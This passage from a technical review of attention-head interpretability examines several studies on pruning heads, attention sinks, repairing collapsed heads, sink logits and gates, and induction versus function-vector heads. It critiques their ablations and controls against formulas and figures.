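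They then removed the heads with the highest scores all at once, without retraining, and left the first and last layers intact. The accuracy column below averages eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 → 64.1 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
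| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 → 64.3 | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6 → 69.4 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3 → 63.1 | 7.7 → 20.6 |

The accuracies are 2.5 to 12 points higher than those from a version of Wanda adapted to remove whole components. But the ranking did worse on perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B, where the Wanda version raised it only to 10.8 at the same pruning ratio.

The results are less reassuring on GSM8K, where models write out their solutions. Removing 12.5 percent of heads lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 66.7 percent in Gemma-3-12B and from 49.1 to 44.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell further in Gemma-3-4B, from 39.2 to 26.3, and in Qwen3-4B, from 86.1 to 31.7. The same pruning had lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by less than a point.

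Removing collapsed heads couldn't cause a loss like that, so many of the removed heads were probably only dormant. Sok and colleagues scored heads at the first step of answering a multiple-choice question, and a head that adds almost nothing then may be active in the middle of a calculation. Some of the roughly 144 heads removed from Qwen3-4B may also have been backups for each other, and small errors can build up over a long solution. Measuring the same heads' output lengths while the intact model solves GSM8K problems would directly test whether they were only dormant.

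### Removing the first token instead

Heads that attend to the first token seem dispensable, yet removing the token itself can do serious harm. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts a well-known example in which a model processing a long stream of text discards the keys and values of old tokens to save memory. Its perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens are gone, but keeping just four of them restores it.

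The formula for the sink explains the apparent contradiction. Deleting head A when it attends mostly to the marker removes a contribution of only 0.105. Deleting the marker's key and value while head A keeps running makes the remaining weights sum to one again, so the head's contribution grows twentyfold, back to 2.1. In a real model, hundreds of heads would write at full strength in places where they normally write almost nothing. Consistent with this, zeroing the value of a near-zero sink did much less harm to the image models in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* than blocking attention to it.

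Leaving the marker out of the input has a milder effect, because another token then comes first and can take over as the sink. Peng and colleagues counted how many heads give the first position an average weight above 0.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the marker lowered this share from 94 to 89 percent overall, but from the third layer onwards it stayed at 95 percent. The loss still rose from 2.66 to 2.79.

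In Mistral-7B, by contrast, removing the marker cut the share from 87 to 2 percent but slightly improved the loss, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral learned to work without a sink at the first position because it was trained with a sliding window, which stops later tokens in a long text from attending to its beginning. So the harm from removing the first token depends on how a model was trained, and it isn't evidence that the individual heads attending to that token are important.

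### Can collapsed heads be repaired?

If a collapsed head is wasted capacity, retraining it might be better than removing it. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) tried this on the BLOOM family of language models. In four models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31 to 44 percent of heads gave more than half of their attention to the first token.

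In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schallon gave the affected heads new random query, key and value weights and set their output projections to zero, so that at first they would add nothing. Training then updated these heads while the rest of the model stayed frozen. A first pass treated 108 heads and a second treated 39 more:

| | Original | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
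| Heads classed as healthy, of 384 | 242 | 341 | 379 |
| Training perplexity | 16.99 | 15.13 | 15.10 |
| Perplexity on 12 held-out prompts | 21.45 | 27.52 | 28.76 |

The model's loss fell by 0.12 nats on the training measure but rose by 0.29 on the held-out prompts. Schallon attributes the rise to the training text, a specialized collection with a lot of HTML and code. He repeated the first pass on C4, a large collection of ordinary web pages, and all 108 heads again became healthy by the paper's definition. Perplexity fell from 32.42 to 29.30 on 50 other C4 texts, but rose to 29.59 on the 12 prompts.

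The C4 run supports Schallon's explanation that the model was adapting to its training text. But almost any successful fine-tuning makes a model better on text like its training data, so the result doesn't show that the repaired heads were responsible. The test sets are also small. The 50 C4 texts total 4,024 tokens, and each of the 12 prompts is one sentence or line of code.

**Which heads collapse.** Schallon blames ALiBi, the scheme BLOOM uses to represent position. ALiBi lowers the score of each earlier token by its distance from the current token times a slope that differs between heads. With $H$ heads per layer, the slope of head $h$ is:

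$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the collapse was concentrated in heads 9 to 15 of 16. Schallon says that these heads have the steepest penalties, but the formula gives them the smallest. Head 0 has a slope of $2^{-0.5}$, or 0.71, head 9 has $2^{-5}$, or 0.031, and head 15 has $2^{-8}$, or 0.004. For a token 100 positions back, the penalties are 71, 3.1 and 0.39. The paper's own table of slopes shows the same pattern.

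The heads that rest on the first token are the ones whose distance penalty is mild enough to let them attend to it. The first token is far from most positions in a text, so a steep slope makes it almost impossible to attend to. At a distance of 100, the penalty multiplies the token's exponential in the softmax by about $10^{-31}$ in head 0 and by 0.68 in head 15. The pattern across heads is real, but it doesn't show that a harsh distance penalty forced these heads to rest on the first token.

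As a control, Schallon also trained the collapsed heads without first giving them new weights. After 15 epochs, or passes through the training text, none had become healthy. This was a fair test of whether ordinary training moves a head's attention off the first token. But Schallon reports no perplexity for the control, so the comparison can't show whether repairing the heads improved the model more than plain fine-tuning would have.

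Another of Schallon's experiments suggests that repair wasn't needed for the improvement. Giving new weights to 18 more heads, 14 of them already healthy, lowered the training perplexity to 12.70 before it rose again. The gain may have come mostly from more freshly trained weights to fit the text. Schallon also reports that the training perplexity rose as the model memorized its small corpus, but perplexity on memorized text should fall, so it is unclear what this perplexity measures.

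The control may also have failed for a technical reason. Schallon trained in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit number format. In this format, adding a typical training step of 0.00005 to a weight of 0.02 rounds back to 0.02, but adding it to zero gives about 0.00005. If the model stored its weights this way, the original weights may hardly have moved, while the zeroed output projections could still change.

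It is also unclear whether the first pass trained only the 108 heads it was supposed to. Schallon reports 40 million trained weights for the 39 heads of the second pass, about a million per head, but 302 million for the 108 heads of the first. At about a million per head, 302 million matches the total for all 288 heads in the 18 layers involved. The figure may include weights that Schallon froze by other means. If it doesn't, the first pass also changed many heads that were supposed to stay fixed.

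The main result, that 379 of 384 heads are healthy, is based on attention weights from a single diagnostic prompt. A head with random queries and keys usually spreads its attention widely. If it attends equally to every available position in a 100-token prompt, its average weight on the first token is only 0.05, far below the cutoff of 0.5. A new head can therefore be classified as healthy before it has learned anything, even while its output projection is still zero.

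Schallon also takes the coherent text written by all versions of the model as the main sign that the recovery is genuine, but the original model wrote coherently too, when these heads supposedly did little. Schallon did not ablate the repaired heads. If ablating them raised the loss on ordinary text more than ablating the same heads in the original model does, that would show the repair had made them useful. Measuring the length of the original heads' output vectors on many kinds of text would show how many had collapsed. Only three had a first-token weight above 0.95, and a head with a weight of 0.6 still writes at 40 percent of full strength.

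### Designs that let a head abstain

Some recent models give a head a way to write nothing without attending to the first token. One is the extra softmax term in gpt-oss, a learned sink logit $b_h$ that acts as the score of one more token:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,j})}{\exp(b_h)+\sum_{k\le t}\exp(s_{t,k})}$$

The extra token has no value vector, so any weight it receives adds nothing to the output. In the small model, a $b_h$ of 5.25 shrinks head A's output to 5 percent, as the marker did. Although $b_h$ is fixed, the head can still contribute much more when a token matches well. If "Mary" had a score of 8.2, it would receive 95 percent of the weight.

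The other common design is an output gate, which multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. The head calculates this number from the residual stream at the current position, using a learned vector $w_h$ and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$g_t = \sigma(w_h\cdot x_t)$$

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which giving each head its own gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Sharing one gate value across all heads reduced it only to 30.1 percent. The paper's own models, with about a million parameters, did not show the effect, so it may depend on scale.

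Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained otherwise identical models with and without sink logits. At 350 million parameters, the model without them gave the first token 11 percent of its attention and shrank that token's value vector to about a third of the usual length. In the model with sink logits, the first token received 0.7 percent of the attention and its value vector had a normal length, but the sink logits absorbed 53 percent of the attention. In gpt-oss-20b, they absorb between 34 and 48 percent. Heads in models with sink logits still abstain a great deal, even though the sink no longer appears in their attention maps.

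In gpt-oss, a low weight on the first token is little evidence that a head is active, and Sok and colleagues acknowledge that their sink score would stop working in such a model. An experimenter looking for inactive heads has to add up the weight on every kind of sink or, more simply, measure the length of each head's output. Fu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 requires the same care because it has sink logits but still gives substantial attention to the first token.

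Sink logits improved performance only slightly in Wang's experiments. They lowered the loss by 0.019 nats at 10 million parameters, by 0.005 at 124 million, and by 0.001 to 0.027 across three training runs at 350 million. An ordinary first-token sink seems to be a fairly good substitute for a built-in way for a head to add almost nothing. Peng and colleagues improved models by getting such a sink to form earlier in training, with results comparable to those of output gates.

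Gates can also remove one kind of sink while another becomes more common. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* added output gates to an image model, and near-zero sinks fell from an average of 0.25 per image to zero, while sinks that add a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Counting sinks without looking at their values would have suggested that the gates made things worse, but image classification accuracy rose slightly, from 60.2 to 61.0 percent.

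### When a few heads do most of the work

Fu and colleagues use "head collapse" to mean something else, the uneven use of heads across a layer. They compare attention heads to a mixture of experts (the "MoE" in their title), in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Such models can come to rely on the same few experts and rarely use the others. In an attention layer, each head acts as an expert, and the factor that scales its output acts as the router. That factor is either one minus the sink weight or the value of an explicit gate.

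They average this factor over all tokens to get an importance score for each head. A layer's unevenness is the standard deviation of its heads' scores divided by their mean. If four heads score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.35, and the unevenness is 1.15. If all four score 0.3, the unevenness is 0.

Head use became more uneven during training in standard models, models with sink logits and models with output gates. The unevenness rose earliest and most sharply with output gates, presumably because those models don't have to learn a sink first. So giving heads a cleaner way to add almost nothing didn't make their use more even. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the same few heads in a layer were the most active on every dataset. This looks more like permanent collapse than the switching between code and prose in Llama 2.

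To counter this, Fu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of each layer's unevenness. They trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, using each of the three kinds of attention, with and without the penalty. The penalty improved the prediction of held-out text in all nine comparisons and raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.15 to 1.40 points. With it, the most active heads also varied more from one dataset to another.

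This is better evidence than the BLOOM study provides that idle heads can be wasted capacity, because the models compared differed only in the penalty and the improvement appeared on held-out text. The gains are modest, however. In the standard 2-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the bits needed to encode each byte of that text by 0.6 percent.

Like Schallon's definition of a healthy head, the importance score measures how active a head is, not what it writes. Because the penalty acts directly on that score, a head could satisfy the penalty by attending to ordinary tokens and writing vectors that later layers don't use. Ablating the heads one by one in models trained with and without the penalty would show whether the balanced model's predictions depend on more heads.

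## What the measurements show about the jobs heads do

Wang and colleagues could assign each head in the IOI circuit a job, such as copying a name, because the task is narrow and has one right answer. Researchers have tried to do the same for much broader abilities, and in several cases a later ablation changed the conclusion about what the heads do.

### Who does the in-context learning?

In-context learning means improving at a task by using the prompt, with no change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues credited most of it to induction heads. These heads formed in their models early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models showed no such jump, since an induction head normally needs an earlier head to mark what came before each token.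 One-layer models improved too when the researchers let them mix the previous token's key into each key, which does the same marking.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports ablations in which almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. The paper describes its ablations of small models with MLPs as only suggestive. It has no ablations of its largest models, so the case that induction heads drive in-context learning there rests mainly on correlations.

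Two other groups later found a rival candidate, function-vector heads (FV heads), which carry a summary of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. If a researcher adds up these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts and inserts the sum into a run on another prompt, the model can start giving antonyms without having seen any examples of them. To find FV heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average $\bar{o}^{(h)}$ over intact prompts for the task:

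$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = f\big(\tilde{x};\, o^{(h)} \to \bar{o}^{(h)}\big)[y] - f(\tilde{x})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$. A high score means that the head's average output alone partly restores the model's performance on the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They calculated FV scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, using prompts with ten examples each. They then mean-ablated between 1 and 20 percent of heads, starting with the highest-scoring.

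The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by FV score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But FV heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. In a model with 1,024 heads, an FV head at the 92nd percentile ranks about 82nd by induction score, so removing the top 10 percent of induction heads removes it too.

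Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, but when they removed induction heads they kept any that were also in the top 2 percent of FV heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two kinds grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

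They give three reasons why earlier evidence had pointed to induction heads. Earlier ablations had removed heads that were both induction heads and FV heads, and much of the work used small models. The third and largest factor was the metric, because Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss along a text, not accuracy on tasks shown by example. On that metric, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in most of the larger models, though less so as size increased. So the two studies disagree mostly about what to call in-context learning.

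*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the exclusion test in three models with about 3 billion parameters each and found the same split. With 9 percent of heads ablated, the damage from losing FV heads leveled off after the early part of a text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing, presumably because a longer text contains more to copy.

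The balance also depended on how the model got its depth. One model started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, and another ran the same block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model trained on the same text did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

However, the comparison gives FV heads an advantage, because the FV score measures a causal effect on tasks shown by example, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Testing on new tasks keeps the result from being circular, but a more even comparison would also select induction heads by a causal test. Excluding the heads that score high on both measures also can't show which of the two properties makes those heads useful.

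### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the final FV heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, but no head changed from an FV head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism, which then replaces it. They also consider that FV heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They think this second explanation is less likely, because removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. The first explanation doesn't account for the FV heads that never had a high induction score.

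*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) raises another difficulty for the stepping-stone idea. HAPAX, a model trained with little reward for copying, also developed FV heads that mattered for learning from examples. Removing two previous-token heads brought an ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less harm to HAPAX. So copying may help FV heads form without being necessary.

Accuracy on tasks shown by example began to rise when induction heads appeared, thousands of steps before FV heads did, so FV heads can't explain the early improvement. Either induction heads caused the early improvement and later became unnecessary, or something else that formed at the same time caused it.

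### Heads that emerge in reasoning training

Park and colleagues looked for heads that take on a job when developers train an existing model to reason step by step. They used a form of attribution patching to build circuits before and after this training, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the later circuit. When models learned by imitating written solutions, many heads emerged and most stayed in the circuit. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, fewer heads emerged, and they entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated.

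The circuits may partly reflect style, because the paired inputs differed in how the response began, with openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model and "To determine the molecular" for the original. Some emergent heads may therefore just help produce a different kind of opening.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, zeroing the emergent heads lowered scores slightly. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version, where AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions:

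| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| Emergent reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 | 37.3 |
| Heads for trivia questions | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 | 34.3 |

Removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score by the equivalent of four problems out of 30. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads can confuse the model. But removing the trivia heads raised the score almost as much, so the increase is weak evidence about reasoning heads in particular, and it may be noise.

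The effect looks larger in a separate training run, in which the model learned from written solutions. Zeroing about ten emergent heads after training brought its benchmark scores close to zero in many cases. Interpreting this result requires knowing how zeroing ten random heads from the same layers would affect the scores.

### Receiver heads and their controls

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did use such a control. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with 1,920 heads and measured how much attention each sentence of its reasoning received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate this attention on a few sentences, often ones that state a plan or cast doubt on an earlier step. The researchers call these receiver heads and rank them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

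They ablated the top 128, 256 or 512 receiver heads and, for comparison, the same number of other heads from each layer. The model answered 32 mathematics problems 16 times each. Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The other results were:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
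| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 512 receiver heads lowered the score by 36.4 points, while removing 512 control heads lowered it by 26.8, a difference of 9.6 points (p = 0.02). Nearly three quarters of the loss therefore came from removing more than a quarter of the model's heads, regardless of which ones.

The p-value accounts for variation between the 32 problems but not between draws of control heads, which can vary a lot. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were among the top 512, so the control set had to include some of them. That overlap probably made the difference look smaller. The experiment supports the claim that heads with narrowly focused attention matter somewhat more to this model's reasoning than other heads in the same layers.

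### When importance depends on the MLP

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, examined four transformers that process video, each with 384 heads. They mean-ablated a random quarter of the heads 3,000 times, and each time trained a simple classifier on the model's output to recognize actions. A head's importance is the average loss of accuracy over the $N_h$ trials that removed it:

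$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n:\,h\in S_n} D(S_n)$$

$S_n$ is the set of heads removed in trial $n$, and $D$ is the drop in accuracy. Every trial also removes 95 other heads, sometimes including a given head's backups, so this score can reflect that head's contribution.

In one of the models, V-JEPA, removing the most important quarter of heads lowered accuracy at recognizing actions by 34.3 points. It also lowered accuracy by 19 to 31 points on three other tasks, including recognizing which way an object moves. Removing the least important quarter slightly improved accuracy on all four tasks.

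Yang and colleagues then set the output of one block's MLP to zero and ranked the heads in that block again. In the six blocks they tested, some heads moved a long way up or down. Some of this movement could be noise in the estimates, which ranking the heads twice with the MLP intact would reveal. But removing the MLP's effect could also change the order. Suppose head P adds 2 to the right answer's score, and its output causes the MLP to subtract 1.5. Head Q adds 1, and its output causes the MLP to add another 1. Removing P then lowers the score by 0.5, and removing Q lowers it by 2. With the MLP's output set to zero, removing P lowers the score by 2 and removing Q lowers it by 1, so their order reverses even though both heads' outputs are unchanged.

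In another experiment, they kept only the less important half of V-JEPA's heads, froze them, and retrained the MLPs. This restored part of the lost accuracy. Since the heads were frozen, the MLPs must have learned to make better use of the remaining heads' output. A head's importance score can therefore change when the components that read its output change, just as it can change with the task or with which other heads are present.

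Importance scores for single heads also failed to predict which group of heads mattered most to V-JEPA's performance. Removing the quarter of heads that attend over the shortest distances within a frame lowered performance by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for the quarter with the highest scores. Each of these short-range heads mostly moves information between neighboring patches, but a chain of them can carry it across the frame. Yang and colleagues tested this by slightly changing the central patch. By the later layers, a model with only the more local half of its heads responded more strongly at the edge of the frame than one with only the long-range half.

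They also gave the ablated local heads fixed attention weights that depended only on the distance and direction between patches. This recovered 56 percent of the loss, compared with 27 percent for the high-importance heads. Much of what the local heads do evidently doesn't require attention weights that change from video to video.

### Specialists, several jobs, or groups

Some heads mostly do one job. The best example is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which mostly does copy suppression. Removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B ruins the model's mathematics but barely affects its scores on general benchmarks, which also suggests that those heads are specialized.

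Some heads that Olsson and colleagues found in a model with 13 billion parameters are hard to describe by a single job. One head attends to the right token when random sequences repeat, but it also attends from a word in a German sentence to the matching part of its English and French versions. Another copies random sequences and also recognizes categories in lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head puts about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories.

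**Heads with several jobs.** The clearest evidence comes from Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026). Wang gave three Pythia models examples of number pairs labeled A or B by a hidden rule, and selected heads that were sensitive to the labels. Some of these heads, called writers, support the right label, and others, called cancellers, oppose it. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, zeroing the writers lowered the right label's log-probability relative to the wrong label's by 0.25 nats, and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both barely changed it, so an experimenter who ablated only the whole group would have concluded that these heads didn't matter.

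The same cancellers also help the model on another task, giving antonyms. Zeroing these heads lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 on that task. It slightly raised the right answer's logit on questions about capital cities, so the drop on antonyms can't simply be general damage.

It is less certain that the cancellers impair the model's use of the examples. Zeroing them raised accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 percent, but if the pairs and rules were drawn evenly, always giving the more common label would score 61 percent. Part of the gain may have come from the ablation making the model favor that label.

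A head can also do the same thing in two tasks but help with one and hurt the other. Head 10.7's copy suppression helps on ordinary text and hurts on IOI. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also use one operation for different tasks. If earlier layers represent an English word and its French translation similarly, a head that finds a match and retrieves what follows could help with both copying and translation. A head with several jobs may therefore sometimes be performing one operation that has several uses. But neither several operations nor one operation with several uses explains why removing a group of heads together can reduce performance far more than their separate scores suggest.

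**Some jobs are spread over groups of heads.** Examples include the local heads in V-JEPA and the community around GPT-2 small's induction heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) shows how heads can divide up a job. It uses prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3", so the model has to infer that it should add one. Several heads each supply a different part of this "+1" function, and only their combined output implements it for all the digits.

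Heads can also depend on each other in sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed heads that track which hidden set of rules generated a sequence. Induction heads then became worse at finding the right token, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm.

The view that heads work only in groups doesn't explain why removing a single head sometimes destroys an ability. It can also fit almost any result if the experimenter chooses the group afterwards, and many circuits are not specific to their tasks.

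I think the evidence best fits the view that individual heads perform fairly simple operations and that abilities depend on combinations of heads. An experimenter can test whether a particular head attends to the token that followed an earlier match. But many components contribute to in-context learning or reasoning, so it's not surprising that the list of heads held responsible changes with the metric and the controls.

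### Is a head the right unit?

A head is a natural unit for studying where information comes from, because it has a single set of attention weights at each position. It is a less natural unit for studying what that information is, because a head with 64 or 128 dimensions can write several independent pieces of information, and ablating the head removes all of them at once. The S-inhibition heads, for example, send both a name's identity and its position.

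Splitting a head into its individual dimensions doesn't solve this. For any invertible matrix $M$, one can replace $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$, and the head's output stays exactly the same:

$$(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V) = W_O W_V$$

Every dimension inside the head now holds a different mixture, so a score for "dimension 12" depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Changing $M$ doesn't change directions in the residual stream, so the scores for those directions don't depend on that choice. The dose experiments used such directions for their attention components.

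Another approach is to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Park and colleagues used existing dictionaries for the residual stream to compare Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to reason. The two models had separate dictionaries whose features didn't correspond, so they could compare only totals for each layer. To save computation, they also didn't split the attention layers into heads. The results suggested that attention in the first layer had become more important, but didn't show which heads were responsible. Heads are easier to compare between the two models than dictionary features are, because fine-tuning keeps the heads' numbering.

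One can also split a head's output by source position. The term $\alpha_{t,j}W_O^{(h)}v_j$ is the contribution from position $j$, and these terms add up to the whole output. Wang split the output this way for the canceller that opposed the right answer most strongly in the smallest model, and almost all of its opposition came from the labels in the examples. When Wang kept the attention weights fixed but shuffled the values between positions, 82 percent of the opposition disappeared on one family of rules and 52 percent on the other.

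Measuring units smaller than a head could also help settle whether a head has two jobs. An experimenter could remove one direction at a time from a canceller's output and test the model on labels and antonyms. If different directions matter for the two tasks, the head produces a separate signal for each. If the same direction matters for both, the head probably performs one operation that later layers use in different ways.
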